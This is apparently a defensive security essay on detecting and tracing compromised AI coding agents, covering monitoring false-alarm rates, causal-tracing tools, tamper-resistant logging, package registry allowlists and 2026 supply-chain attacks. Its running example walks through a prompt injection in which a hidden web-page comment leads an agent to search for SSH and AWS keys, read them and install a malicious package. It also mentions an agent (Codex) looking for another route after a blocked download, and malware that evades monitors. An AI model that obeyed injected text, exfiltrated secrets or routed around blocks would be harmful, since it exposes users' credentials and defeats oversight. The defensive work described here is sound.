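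Mutz and colleagues combined several checks, and their system did better than earlier ones, including on attacks those had missed. They acknowledge that it won't detect an attack whose values look normal. The path to the AWS key is a normal value in a deployment session, so the path alone wouldn't reveal a compromised agent.

The comparison with agents is inexact. An attacker who wanted to imitate a program had to work out its normal sequences of calls, which took skill and effort. An agent can already do ordinary work, and may carry out an injected request in much the same way as any other. But the attacker doesn't fully control how the agent carries out the request, and the agent may do something unusual that reveals the attack. Mimicry should therefore make attacks harder to detect, but not impossible.

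### A norm that keeps changing

Sophos had a rule more than five years old that detected an unusual way of formatting PowerShell commands that attackers had used as a disguise. Coding agents format legitimate commands in a similar way, so the rule began to fire on those too, and Sophos had to make it stricter.

Axelsson (1999) warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a rule must almost never fire on honest activity if false alarms are to stay low enough. That includes activity that didn't exist when somebody wrote the rule. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson made the related argument that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to its training examples, whereas intrusion detection requires finding activity unlike them.

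*How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tests detectors on ordinary computers. The detectors link a machine's processes, files and connections into a graph and learn what that graph normally looks like. On one industrial machine, processes with unfamiliar names, arguments or addresses appeared every day. A cautious detector called Orthrus kept its false positive rate below 1%, but others raised many more false alarms.

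Retraining wouldn't have removed all of the false positives, because for two of the detectors, about half came from activity that was in the training data but rare. A coding agent that deploys to AWS once a quarter would probably cause false positives for the same reason.

*ProvAgent* (2026) reports that Orthrus's strictness led it to miss most real attacks, and in some tests all of them, while several more sensitive detectors overwhelmed analysts with false alarms. The paper proposes a rival system, so its comparison isn't neutral, but the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is familiar.

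An organisation has more control over agents than over network traffic, because it can choose which model and harness its developers use. It can hold back an update, run a standard set of tasks on the new version and adjust the detector before developers switch. This should prevent the sudden flood of alarms that a new model might otherwise cause.

A standard set of tasks doesn't help when users start giving the agent new kinds of work, and it can't establish a very low false positive rate. Confirming a rate of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 uncompromised sessions. Collecting that many takes 300 days at 1,000 sessions a day, and the model or harness will usually have changed by then.

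### What narrow rules, content and ranking add

Most of the figures so far come from detectors that score whole sessions, but narrow rules can do much better. Axelsson compared published tests and found that the anomaly detectors raised at least ten times as many false alarms as his example site could tolerate, while the best signature detectors, which look for known patterns, came close to the required rate. But the signature detectors' detection rates fell sharply on attacks they hadn't seen before, and some of the tests used simulated traffic.

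*SkillGate* (2026) is a narrower detector that scans the skill files coding agents load and flags malicious ones. It wrongly flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files, or 1.13%. This is about a sixth of the rate in Zavrak's test, although one rate counts files and the other counts sessions. A 1.13% rate across 100,000 honest sessions would still mean more than 1,000 false alarms.

A rule has to be narrower still to reach one in 100,000, and naming particular files and programs doesn't guarantee that. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* names both, and fires when an AI tool opens credential files, SSH keys, browser data or shell settings, but it would also fire on the honest twin at step 5.

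A package install script that starts a coding agent with its permission checks off, as in s1ngularity, is strong evidence of an attack even before anyone reads the prompt. A rule that detects this is the best counterexample to the claim that behaviour can't show compromise. However, the rule catches only one technique, and attackers have others. Adding rules would cover more techniques but also produce more false alarms. Ten separate rules that each misfire once in 100,000 sessions would produce about ten false alarms per 100,000 sessions, roughly as many as there are attacks to find.

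Tests by Zavrak and by Mutz and colleagues showed that content can reveal attacks that the order of actions doesn't. But the detector in the base-rate calculation already uses content, and its false positive rate is 0.071. Better use of the text might lower that rate. However, the most useful text in the twin sessions is the user's request and the fetched page, and a detector that compares an action with those is no longer using behaviour alone.

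A weak signal can still be useful for ranking a short list of alerts. An AUROC of 0.975 means that an honest session outranks a compromised one 2.5% of the time, so the average compromised session would have about 2,500 honest ones ahead of it among the 100,000, too many to review. If other rules had already reduced the list to 50 alerts, one of them real, and the score worked equally well on those, only one or two false alarms would rank above the real one on average. The score probably won't work quite as well there, because honest sessions that trigger a rule tend to resemble attacks.

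The choice of signal also matters. A rule that Elastic published in February 2026 finds endpoint alerts that come from an AI tool or a program it started, and marks them critical. This could bring an important alert to the top of the queue where few developers use agents. If most of them do, the week of data from Sophos suggests that legitimate deployments and browser automation would fill the top of the queue.

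### How much an alarm is worth

An alarm from Zavrak's detector multiplies the odds that a session is compromised by $0.927/0.071$, or about 13. Under the assumed rate, that raises the probability of compromise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 770. Reaching 90% would require multiplying the original odds by about 90,000, so the team would need further evidence that multiplies the odds by almost another 7,000.

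Behaviour alone can occasionally show compromise, when uncompromised sessions almost never include the action. The searches and installs in the running example can't show it, because uncompromised agents do the same things for good reasons. An alarm about them justifies a closer look but not a report of a breach. It may also justify pausing the agent before step 5, since a mistaken pause delays the user only briefly, while a missed attack would expose her key.

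The conclusion is weaker for sessions that raise no alarm. If the detector catches real attacks as often as it caught those in Zavrak's test, these figures give an unflagged session less than one chance in 100,000 of being compromised. But the detector is most likely to miss attacks through permitted tools, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that nobody has used the agent this way.

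## Recording what caused each action

The hijacked session and the matching legitimate one differed in the user's request and the content of the fetched page. Recording both helps, but it doesn't show which of them led to the search for keys. Step 4 of the example session came after the page was fetched at step 3, but it also came after the user's request, the reading of `package.json` and any standing instructions the harness had loaded.

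A causal trace is a record that links each action to the input or model output that led to it. For an agent, this requires three kinds of link:

- from an event on the machine, such as the opening of a file, to the tool call that set it off;
- from the tool call to the model response that requested it;
- from the model response to the text that influenced it.

The harness can record exactly which response requested a tool call, because it receives the request and carries it out. Linking events on the machine to the tool calls that caused them requires support from the operating system. Nobody can directly record which text influenced a response, because the model receives the whole prompt at once and its output doesn't identify the passages it depended on, so investigators have to infer this from other evidence.

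The parent identifiers in an ordinary trace don't show what caused each action. In Claude Code's traces, the parent of step 4 is the user's prompt, "Fix the build", whether the idea of searching for keys came from the user, the model or hidden text on the page.

*How Malicious Plugins Transform AI Agents Into Insider Threats*, by Chandran and Kavitha, describes a case from a security company that shows how much recording what caused each action can matter. A coding agent's child processes decrypted the passwords saved in a browser. Process records showed the chain from the agent through a shell and Python to the password store. Every program in the chain was legitimate and signed, but the scripts came from a malicious skill disguised as an approval workflow. The agent was running in a mode that approved commands automatically.

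Very similar activity was almost certainly harmless in the GStack case. Chandran and Kavitha therefore advise investigators to collect the prompt history and session logs along with the process records, so they can tell a user's request from a bad skill or an injection.

### The minimum to record

| What to record | In the example session | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Session and parent identifiers | The session, the request and any subagent involved | The connection between a page one subagent read and a search another made |
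| Origin of each piece of content | The web address of the page at step 3 | The difference between the user's words and a stranger's |
| Full arguments | The command that listed `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh` | Everything except that a shell command ran |
| File paths | `~/.aws/credentials`, as an absolute path | Which secrets the team has to replace |
| Child processes | The package manager and any install scripts | The connection between the install and what its code did |
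| Destinations | The host at step 7 and the process that contacted it | Where the data went, and which program sent it |

For step 4, a record that covers all of this might look like the following:

```json
{
  "session_id": "s-0412",
  "parent_id": "a001",
  "requested_by": "response_04",
  "command": "ls ~/.aws ~/.ssh",
  "context": [
    {"id": "c1", "origin": "user"},
    {"id": "c2", "origin": "file:/home/dev/app/package.json"},
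    {"id": "c3", "origin": "web:docs.example.com/build"}
  ],
  "processes": [
    {"pid": 4102, "parent_pid": 3990,
     "paths": ["/home/dev/.aws", "/home/dev/.ssh"]}
  ],
  "destinations": []
}
```

The `context` list contains everything that could have influenced the command. It narrows the possible causes to three but doesn't show which one led to the command.

The harness has to record where each piece of content came from as it arrives, because this is hard to reconstruct from a finished prompt. The harness should also record which process started it, because the "user" label alone would have given the wrong origin in the s1ngularity attack.

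Teams should check that their host telemetry includes file reads. One of Chandran and Kavitha's published detection rules is meant to find access to browser password stores, but it searches only for files that a program renamed or modified, so it would miss a script that only read the passwords.

### Secrets and private text in the log

A log with full arguments and results will contain secrets. When an agent opens `~/.aws/credentials`, the file's contents appear in the tool result. The harness then includes that result in later prompts, so a monitor that captures model traffic may store another copy of the key each time the agent calls the model. The log will also contain private source code and any personal information the user typed.

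The simplest protection is to remove secret values from the log before it leaves the machine, but keep the paths. Each secret is better replaced with a keyed fingerprint than with the word "redacted". The fingerprint is a short code computed from the secret with a key that only the logging system holds, so a thief can't easily work back from the code to the secret. Identical secrets produce identical codes, so an investigator can still check whether the secret from step 5 is the one that left at step 7.

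Fingerprints only match data that the monitor can read. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the malicious extension compressed and encrypted the stolen credentials before sending them. A search for fingerprints in the outgoing traffic would have found nothing.

Teams also have to decide how long to keep the text of prompts and pages. Arize recommends keeping traces long enough to search them when somebody discloses a new compromise. Disclosure may take months, as it did with the PromptMink packages, but the privacy risk of stored prompts grows with every session. A reasonable policy is to delete full prompts and pages after a few weeks, but keep identifiers, paths, destinations, package names and fingerprints for a year or more. Investigators will then be unable to read the text of older pages in the logs.

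### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands as the developer can usually edit or delete any log the developer can, and so can a malicious package. The harness should therefore send each record to another machine as soon as it exists, using a login that can add records but can't change or remove them.

The attackers who later published the malicious Nx Console tried to hide what they had done. Hsu reports in *Postmortem*, the maintainers' account of the attack, that the attackers used a stolen GitHub token to delete the records of automated jobs in several repositories, starting within about a minute of their first malicious commit. GitHub's separate audit log still held evidence of their actions, and the maintainers later used it to work out when the attackers had used the token. But nobody was monitoring that log, so the evidence went unnoticed for a week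 while the attackers prepared the next stage.

Records collected in the kernel, the operating system's privileged core, are harder to fake because an ordinary program can't alter what happens there. But an attacker who gains administrator access can switch the monitor off. The Nx Console code tried to gain this access on Linux. Even if it had then switched the monitor off, records already sent to another machine would have survived, and a sudden gap in them would have been worth an alert.

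A protected log can still contain false information. If malware controls the harness, it can send invented spans to the collector, which will store them unchanged. The best way to detect this is to compare the spans with kernel records from the same machine.

### AgentSight: connecting responses to system events

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, links what the model requested to what happened on the machine. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, which checks each program for safety before loading it. AgentSight works in four steps:

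1. **Capture the model traffic.** The agent encrypts its messages to the model. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that do the encryption and decryption, so it can copy prompts and responses as plain text without any change to the agent.
2. **Capture system events.** Other probes record when a process starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, meaning the processes it started, the processes those started, and so on.
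3. **Join the two.** AgentSight uses process ancestry, timing and arguments. It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear in both the response and the event.
4. **Ask for a judgement.** A second language model receives the joined record and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

At step 4 of the example session, the model's response would contain the command that lists the two folders. A fraction of a second later, the harness would start a shell with that command. AgentSight would attribute the shell's file access to that response because the shell descends from the agent, starts soon after the response, and has arguments that match the command.

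Together these clues are strong evidence, but they don't establish causes definitively, contrary to what Zheng and colleagues say. Two subagents inside one harness may request similar commands within the same half second. A shell command may also contain a variable or wildcard, in which case the path in the response won't match the path the shell opens.

In the staged theft of `/etc/passwd`, the joining step reduced 521 events to 37 that covered the whole chain from the page fetch to the attempted theft. This was one case study, and the researchers didn't report how the second model scored benign builds, so the false positive rate is unknown.

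Monitoring slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average over three tasks. The largest slowdown was 4.9%, for writing code, and the smallest was 0.4%, for compiling a repository. These figures are rough because each task ran only three times with the monitor and three times without it, agents vary from run to run, and even the 4.9% slowdown was only about one second. They still suggest that monitoring adds little time.

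### Labels that follow processes and files

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that AgentSight's method would miss. A compromised agent writes a script and adds it to cron, the Linux program that runs jobs on a schedule. An hour later, cron starts the script, which connects to the attacker. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would drop its events, and an hour is far outside the method's half-second window.

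AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to whatever the agent touches. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives that exchange a number, say 17. A process the agent starts inherits 17 as its label, and when that process writes a file, the file gets the label too. If cron opens the file an hour later, the label passes to cron's process and then to any network connection that process makes. An investigator who starts from the connection can look up exchange 17.

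Labels can spread too far. If an agent edits the settings file that every new terminal reads, the label could reach everything the developer does from then on. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a reference to the old one. It also does not replace a newer label with an older one, and users can set labels to expire.

Bao and colleagues staged two attacks. In the cron attack, the labels linked the later network connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In the other attack, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session followed it after an ordinary user request. The label on the file linked the two sessions.

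The AgentLoupe paper argues from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would fail in both cases, but doesn't test it on either. The paper also acknowledges not measuring how often AgentLoupe's labels create false links or miss real ones. In its speed tests, AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a simpler system that doesn't capture prompts at all. They point out that AgentSight has no stated way to connect a file the agent wrote to an unrelated program that reads it later. Agent-Warden marks the agent and passes the mark on according to four rules:

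- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A marked process marks any file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes associated with whatever influenced it.

The researchers write this as an update to a row of zeros and ones, $\tau$, with one entry for each process and file:

$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \vee \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right).$$

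Here $C^{(t)}$ is a matrix with a single 1, in row $i$ and column $j$, when the event at time $t$ passes influence from $i$ to $j$, and $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. The formula marks $j$ if $i$ or $j$ was already marked. For example, the row for an agent, a script, a file and an unrelated program, in that order, starts as $(1,0,0,0)$ because only the agent is marked. It becomes $(1,1,0,0)$ when the agent starts the script, $(1,1,1,0)$ when the script writes the file and $(1,1,1,1)$ when the other program reads the file.

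The formula never turns a 1 back into a 0, so the marks keep spreading as a coding agent edits many files and other programs read those files and write more. On a busy machine, a mark may eventually show little more than that an agent worked there earlier.

Cui and colleagues tested a scripted chain in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an independent program then read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two kinds of processor. Langfuse, a product that records traces inside the agent's own software, could not trace the chain past the file. The researchers had designed the workload to exercise their rules, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't show how well they would work against an unplanned attack.

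| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the link | Ancestry, timing and arguments | Numbered labels on processes, files and connections | A mark on processes and files |
| Security test | One injection | Two staged attacks | One scripted chain, repeated 120 times |
| Added running time | 0.4% to 4.9% | 4.5% to 8.0% | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| Main gap | Delayed actions and processes outside the agent's tree | Unknown rate of false and missing links | No prompts or network traffic |

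The running times come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Agent-Warden's marks disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory, so malware that waits for a restart would lose its mark.

All three groups tested on Linux, but many developers use macOS or Windows. None of the three systems records which text in the prompt influenced the model. An investigator can use label 17 to find the exchange, but its prompt may contain a user request, a dozen files and a web page.

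### AgentTracer: from a suspicious call back to the text

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to find that text. An investigator gives it the logs and one suspicious call, such as a file deletion, and it looks for the content that led to that call. It doesn't monitor sessions.

The method first cuts the log down to the part between the suspicious call and the user request before it. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the request and whatever tool calls brought in or changed, such as pages and files. It links these nodes using the agent's recorded reasoning. For example, if the agent wrote that it would list two folders because a page recommended it, the link runs from the page to the folders.

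AgentTracer then works out what the request allowed. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a payroll file and send the summary to an auditor if the total exceeds a million dollars. This implicitly permits finding and reading the file, but not sending the whole file or sending anything to another address. A language model fills in these details using a knowledge base that covers 11 types of operation.

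Each call then faces three checks:

- **Action:** is this the requested operation, or one that supports it?
- **Target:** is it acting on something within the request's scope?
- **Constraint:** does it respect conditions such as an amount or a required confirmation?

A call is aligned if, for at least one part of the user's task, it violates none of these. Otherwise it is misaligned. AgentTracer follows the misaligned links backwards from the suspicious call. If they lead to external content, it reports an injection and the point in the log where the content entered. If they don't, it treats the problem as a possible mistake by the agent.

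In the example session, fetching documentation supports a build repair, so step 3 would probably be aligned. Listing `~/.ssh` would fail the target check. The install at step 6 is harder to judge because a build repair sometimes needs a new package, and the result depends on how the knowledge base treats such installs.

Yao and colleagues collected logs of successful attacks from two public test suites and mixed them with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls from five months of Codex use. Across 300 attacks from each suite, AgentTracer found the exact injection point in an average of 94.17% of cases. On average, 93.56% of the calls in its reconstructed attack chains were part of the attack, and the chains contained about 90% of the attackers' calls.

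The researchers also tested simpler versions on 100 attacks. Connecting calls by time order instead of by the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy in identifying the injection point from 91% to 74%. This is direct evidence that knowing the agent read a page before it acted is a poor substitute for a causal link. Asking a language model whether each call fitted the request, without the structured checks, lowered accuracy to 64%.

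In 100 sessions without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly labelled 13 of 369 legitimate links as misaligned, a false positive rate of 3.52%. That rate excludes another 25 links where the agent had strayed from the request with no attacker involved. A team would therefore have seen 38 links labelled as misaligned across the 100 sessions.

AgentTracer reports an attack only if it finds a misaligned link and can trace it back to external content. The researchers didn't run this tracing step on the benign sessions. Every suspicious call they traced came from a real attack, whereas most alarms in normal use are false. Security teams most need to know how often AgentTracer would attribute a false alarm to a harmless page, and nobody has measured this.

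AgentTracer also depends on logs that many teams don't have. It needs the agent's reasoning, which may be missing or may not reflect what influenced the model, and it assumes that nobody has altered the log. It traces instructions written in ordinary language, but not what malicious code does after it starts.

### Nx Console: a theft with no tool call

The Nx Console attack of May 2026 is a good test of coverage because the theft didn't involve an agent's tools. When a developer opened a project, the malicious extension started a background task in the editor. The task downloaded a program, which restarted itself as a separate process and let the original process exit. The new process then read AWS, npm and GitHub credentials, SSH keys and Claude Code's configuration.

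No model had requested any of these actions, so an agent's trace would not have recorded them. Arize based the simulated theft for its off-tree read monitor on this attack, but the simulation read files through an agent's file tool, which the real malware never used. Only host telemetry could show the real reads.

The causal systems wouldn't necessarily have done better. AgentSight follows the agent's descendant processes, but this process descended from the editor. AgentLoupe's labels begin with a prompt, and there was none. AgentTracer would have had no tool call to start from. If the malware had read an `.env` file that the agent had once edited, Agent-Warden would have given the malware the agent's mark, wrongly suggesting that the agent's work had led to the theft.

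Ordinary process records are the right evidence here, provided they include each process's parent when the process starts. If the parent exits first, the operating system usually assigns the child a new parent, so later snapshots no longer show the connection to the editor.

Sources disagree about how long the extension was available. Kurmi and an early report in The Hacker News give a window of 11 minutes, from 12:36 to 12:47 UTC. OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, gives about 18. Hsu explains the difference:

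| Time on 18 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | Attacker uploads the extension to Microsoft's marketplace |
| 12:33 | It becomes available on Open VSX, a second marketplace |
| 12:36 | A routine notification email reaches a maintainer |
| 12:47 | The maintainer removes it from Microsoft's marketplace |
| 12:48 | The marketplace registers the removal |
| 13:09 | Open VSX removes it |

The 11-minute figure counts from the email, so 17 or 18 minutes is a better figure for how long the extension was available on Microsoft's marketplace. It was on Open VSX for about 36 minutes, although both early reports had said that marketplace was unaffected. A team that searched its logs only for the 11-minute window could have missed an infected machine.

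The number of victims is also uncertain. Arize's figure of roughly 6,000 machines matches what Hsu describes as a count of activations, which can exceed the number of installs. Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads. The maintainers were still trying to reconcile these numbers when Hsu published the account.

The cause of the attack was an install on another machine a week earlier. On 11 May, an Nx contributor installed a project's dependencies, including a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project was set to block packages less than seven days old, but its version of the package manager pnpm silently ignored the setting. The malware used the contributor's GitHub token within 74 seconds. The package had valid build provenance, but that doesn't indicate what the code will do.

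Labels inside one computer's kernel can't track a stolen token to an attacker's computer and back into a marketplace. The maintainers connected the two events using GitHub's audit log and the contributor's forensic work.

### Tracing steps 3 to 7

Suppose the team in the running example has all the records described here and receives an alert about the connection at step 7. In this version of the story, the documentation page contained a hidden comment. An investigator works backwards:

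| Step | Evidence in the records | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Post data | The process that made the connection descends from the install script of `build-fix-helper` | Recorded by the operating system |
| 6. Install the package | A model response requested the install, and the package name first appears in the hidden comment | Request recorded, influence of the comment inferred |
| 5. Read credentials | The next response after step 4 requested a file that step 4 had listed | Request recorded, influence of the listing inferred |
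| 4. List key folders | A response requested both folders, and the comment contains an instruction to inspect them | Request recorded, influence of the comment inferred |
| 3. Fetch the page | A response requested an address that appears in `package.json` | Request recorded, source of the address inferred |

The table changes how the team should respond to step 5. The agent's read put the AWS key into the model's context, but the install script made the connection, so the investigator should check which files the script opened. If the script read `~/.aws/credentials` itself, blocking the agent at step 5 wouldn't have protected the key. The script may also have read the npm token or `.env` files that the agent never touched, in which case the team would need to replace those secrets too.

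To test whether the comment caused the search, the investigator can replay the session up to the end of step 3 on an isolated machine with fake keys. Models don't always respond the same way, so the investigator should run several replays with the comment and several without it. If the agent lists the key folders in nine of ten replays with the comment and in none of ten without it, the comment is very likely the cause. The replays have to use the same model and settings, so it's best to run them before the provider retires or changes the model.

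If the agent searches just as often without the comment, the investigator should remove the other possible causes in turn, starting with any skills and standing instructions. If the agent keeps searching no matter what the investigator removes, the model most likely searched for a key on its own initiative in steps 4 and 5, even though the install at step 6 still ran an attacker's code.

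## Checking installs against a registry allowlist

A registry allowlist is a list of permitted packages. The server that supplies packages to developers' machines enforces the list, blocking any other package before it reaches them. Tracing an install back to its cause requires logs, replays and time, and the package's code may have run long before the trace is finished.

The list also lets a program decide whether to allow an install by looking up the package, without judging whether the install is odd. For an agent that installs `build-fix-helper` while repairing a build, that judgement would depend on the project, the request and what other agents do. A refusal means only that the install breaks the organisation's policy, so it can be correct even when nobody has attacked the session.

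Somebody still has to decide which packages go on the allowlist. That person can examine a package's age, dependencies and code before any agent installs it, and the decision then applies to every session. However, the registry will block some harmless installs.

### How the registry enforces the list

To enforce the allowlist, the team first points every package manager at an internal registry and blocks connections from developers' machines to public registries. Changing the package managers' settings alone is not enough, because an agent can specify a different registry in its install command, and a project's own files can add one.

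Each install then goes through these steps:

1. When a session begins, the harness obtains a short-lived registry login that belongs only to that session.
2. The package manager requests a package and presents the login.
3. The registry checks the package's name, its version, the source of the stored copy and the hash of its content. If the policy includes a waiting period, the registry also checks the release date.
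4. If every check passes, the registry serves the package. Otherwise it refuses and gives the reason.
5. In both cases, it logs the request, the result of each check and the session's identifier.

Dependencies go through the same checks, since the package manager has to download those too.

The login needs protection too, because a malicious project could try to redirect it to an attacker's server. The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a setting in pnpm 11.10 that helps. It keeps each login with the address it belongs to, and pnpm reads the setting only from the environment or the machine's global configuration, never from a project's files.

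The error code for a refused package should also differ from the code for a package that doesn't exist. Otherwise an investigator can't tell a forbidden package from an invented name.

A team could instead check the command with a hook, a small program that the harness runs before it carries out a command, as Tencent (2026) proposes. A hook can stop an install before any download begins, but it checks only the command, so it can miss dependencies and anything a script installs later. The registry covers both, so a hook works better as an addition to the registry than as a replacement for it.

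### Step 6 at the registry

In the example session, the agent runs `npm install build-fix-helper`. The registry finds no such name on the list and refuses. Joining the registry's log to the causal trace gives a record like this:

```json
{
  "session_id": "s-0412",
  "requested_by": "response_06",
  "command": "npm install build-fix-helper",
  "name_first_seen_in": "web:docs.example.com/build",
  "process": {"pid": 4140, "parent_pid": 3990},
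  "registry": {
    "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:52.417Z",
    "package": "build-fix-helper",
    "failed_check": "name",
    "decision": "refused",
    "policy_version": "2026-10-02"
  }
}
```

The harness supplies the command and the response that requested it, the operating system supplies the process numbers, and the registry supplies the decision to allow or refuse the package. The policy version matters because somebody may later add the package to the allowlist, which would leave an investigator unsure why the registry had refused it.

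This record shows that session s-0412 requested a forbidden package, that the package's name first appeared on a web page, and that the registry didn't deliver the package. It doesn't show that the agent was compromised, because a request for a colleague's new package could leave the same record.

In the version of the session traced earlier, the package's install script made the connection at step 7, so refusing the install would have prevented that connection. But the agent had already read the AWS key at step 5 and could still send it by running its own command.

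The agent may also look for another way to get the package, as Codex did when Sophos blocked its download of Python. The refusal message should include an instruction to stop and ask the user. If the agent then fetches the same package from another address, it has clearly broken the policy, regardless of who caused the violation.

A registry can also record forbidden installs without refusing them. This is a sensible way to start, because a few weeks of records will show which packages the team already uses. In the example, though, recording alone would have let the install script run. If the team adds every recently used package to the allowlist, it may also approve malicious ones, so somebody should review the list before the registry starts blocking.

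### Names or exact versions

The simplest list contains only names. It stops invented, misspelled and planted packages, and it lets developers update approved ones without asking anyone.

An attack in May 2026 that researchers nicknamed Mini Shai-Hulud shows the weakness of this approach. The malware stole the short-lived credentials that projects' automated release jobs use to publish packages, then published infected versions of those same packages. Arize counted more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages across npm and PyPI over two days. Most of the packages were tools for AI developers.

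One victim was TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Any company that used those packages would already have had them on its allowlist, so an allowlist that checks only package names would have let all 84 versions through.

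An allowlist of exact versions would have blocked the malicious releases unless someone had approved them. Updating again might not have helped a team that had installed a bad version, because each package had two malicious versions, published a few minutes apart, according to GitLab's advisory.

The drawback of approving exact versions is that every update to every dependency needs its own approval, and a typical package has dozens of dependencies. A team can generate most of the list from lockfiles that reviewers have already accepted, but only if a person reads the changes to those files, since an agent can also write a lockfile.

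Even a strict allowlist can't clean a machine that has already run the malware, because the commands Mini Shai-Hulud left in `.claude/settings.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json` remain after the package is uninstalled. Arize recommends keeping both files under version control so that any change shows up in the project's history. The registry's log can be used to identify which machines need checking, because it records which sessions downloaded a bad version. Grafana Labs, a monitoring company that the TanStack attack reached on 11 May, gave outside investigators access to its logs in June so they could query its systems.

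### Waiting before using a new release

A waiting period is a defence that takes less work than approving every version. The registry withholds each new release for a few days, in the hope that somebody will find any malware in it before agents can install it.

Several tools now support a minimum release age. GitHub says that since July 2026, its update tool Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates. Socket reports that npm has also introduced a minimum release age.

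The delay works well against attacks that people discover quickly. In the TanStack attack, the first public report came about 20 minutes after the malicious versions appeared, according to devtake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a malicious release of `dforge-mcp`, a package that gives agents extra tools. That release was the newest version for less than 36 minutes in September 2026.

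| Malicious release | What happened | Would a one-day wait have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | First public report after about 20 minutes | Probably |
| `dforge-mcp` | Newest version for under 36 minutes | Yes |
| s1ngularity | On npm for four hours | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Available for about eight hours | Yes |
| PromptMink's main malicious dependency | On npm for more than four months | No |

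These are only attacks that somebody found, so the table says nothing about malware that is still undetected.

A public report also doesn't protect anyone until the registry removes the release. Arize traces the theft of the Nx contributor's token to the TanStack compromise, so the install that caused the theft probably came almost an hour after the first report. That install happened 77 minutes after the release was published.

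The contributor's version of pnpm ignored the waiting period, but an internal registry would have applied it. This is a strong reason to enforce it at the registry rather than on each machine.

Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits to install new releases, because companies like Socket examine releases whether or not anyone is installing them. In the TanStack case, Socket and an outside researcher raised the alarm. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers who use npm's optional staging area can approve a release only after malware scanning has finished. Waiting is a greater concern with malware that scanners don't recognise, which may come to light only when it harms someone.

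The registry should measure the age of each file as well as the release. A single PyPI release can contain several files for different platforms, and someone with publishing access used to be able to add a new file to an old release. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, reports that PyPI now freezes older releases, so an unfamiliar hash for an old PyPI version should now have fewer innocent explanations.

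### Turning off install scripts

An approved package can do less damage if its scripts don't run during installation. Since version 12, released on 8 July 2026, npm has run dependencies' install scripts only if the project allows them. By default, it also doesn't fetch packages from git repositories or other web addresses.

GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that git installs were restricted because a package from a git repository could run code during installation even when the developer had turned scripts off. The new default would also have blocked the install in Khan's attack on Cline's issue-sorting agent, because that install fetched a package from a git commit.

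GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a command that lists the scripts npm would block, and others that allow or deny them for each package. npm writes the decisions to `package.json`, which the team should commit along with its code.

An agent that can run npm commands or edit `package.json` can change the list itself, either with the approval command or directly in the file. A reviewer should therefore have to accept any change to the list, and automated builds should use only the accepted copy.

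Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* quotes the security researcher Paul McCarty, who expects many developers to approve blocked scripts without reading them because they want the build to finish. He also expects some honest maintainers to use strange workarounds, which would make malicious packages harder to tell from legitimate ones.

A later attack suggests that adoption takes time. On 4 August, somebody took over the GitHub account behind `keyv`, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads. The SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the malware reached more than 1,280 packages within hours. Every infected package relied on a script that npm 12 blocks by default. Many of the affected machines were therefore probably running older versions, using other package managers or allowing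 the scripts.

Blocking scripts wouldn't have stopped the malicious release of `dforge-mcp` either, because it started its attack only when somebody launched the tool server.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

Some teams want the registry to check each package's signed build provenance. The malicious Cline release had none, which would have been a useful warning.

But the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, because the attackers used TanStack's own release system. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case on npm. Within weeks, on 1 June, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's packages with a credential-stealing worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that these packages also had valid provenance and passed npm's other publishing checks. The malicious releases of `keyv` and `dforge-mcp` passed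 too.

The signatures were accurate in all these cases. They certified that a particular system had built the package from particular source code, but the attackers had changed the source code or the release process.

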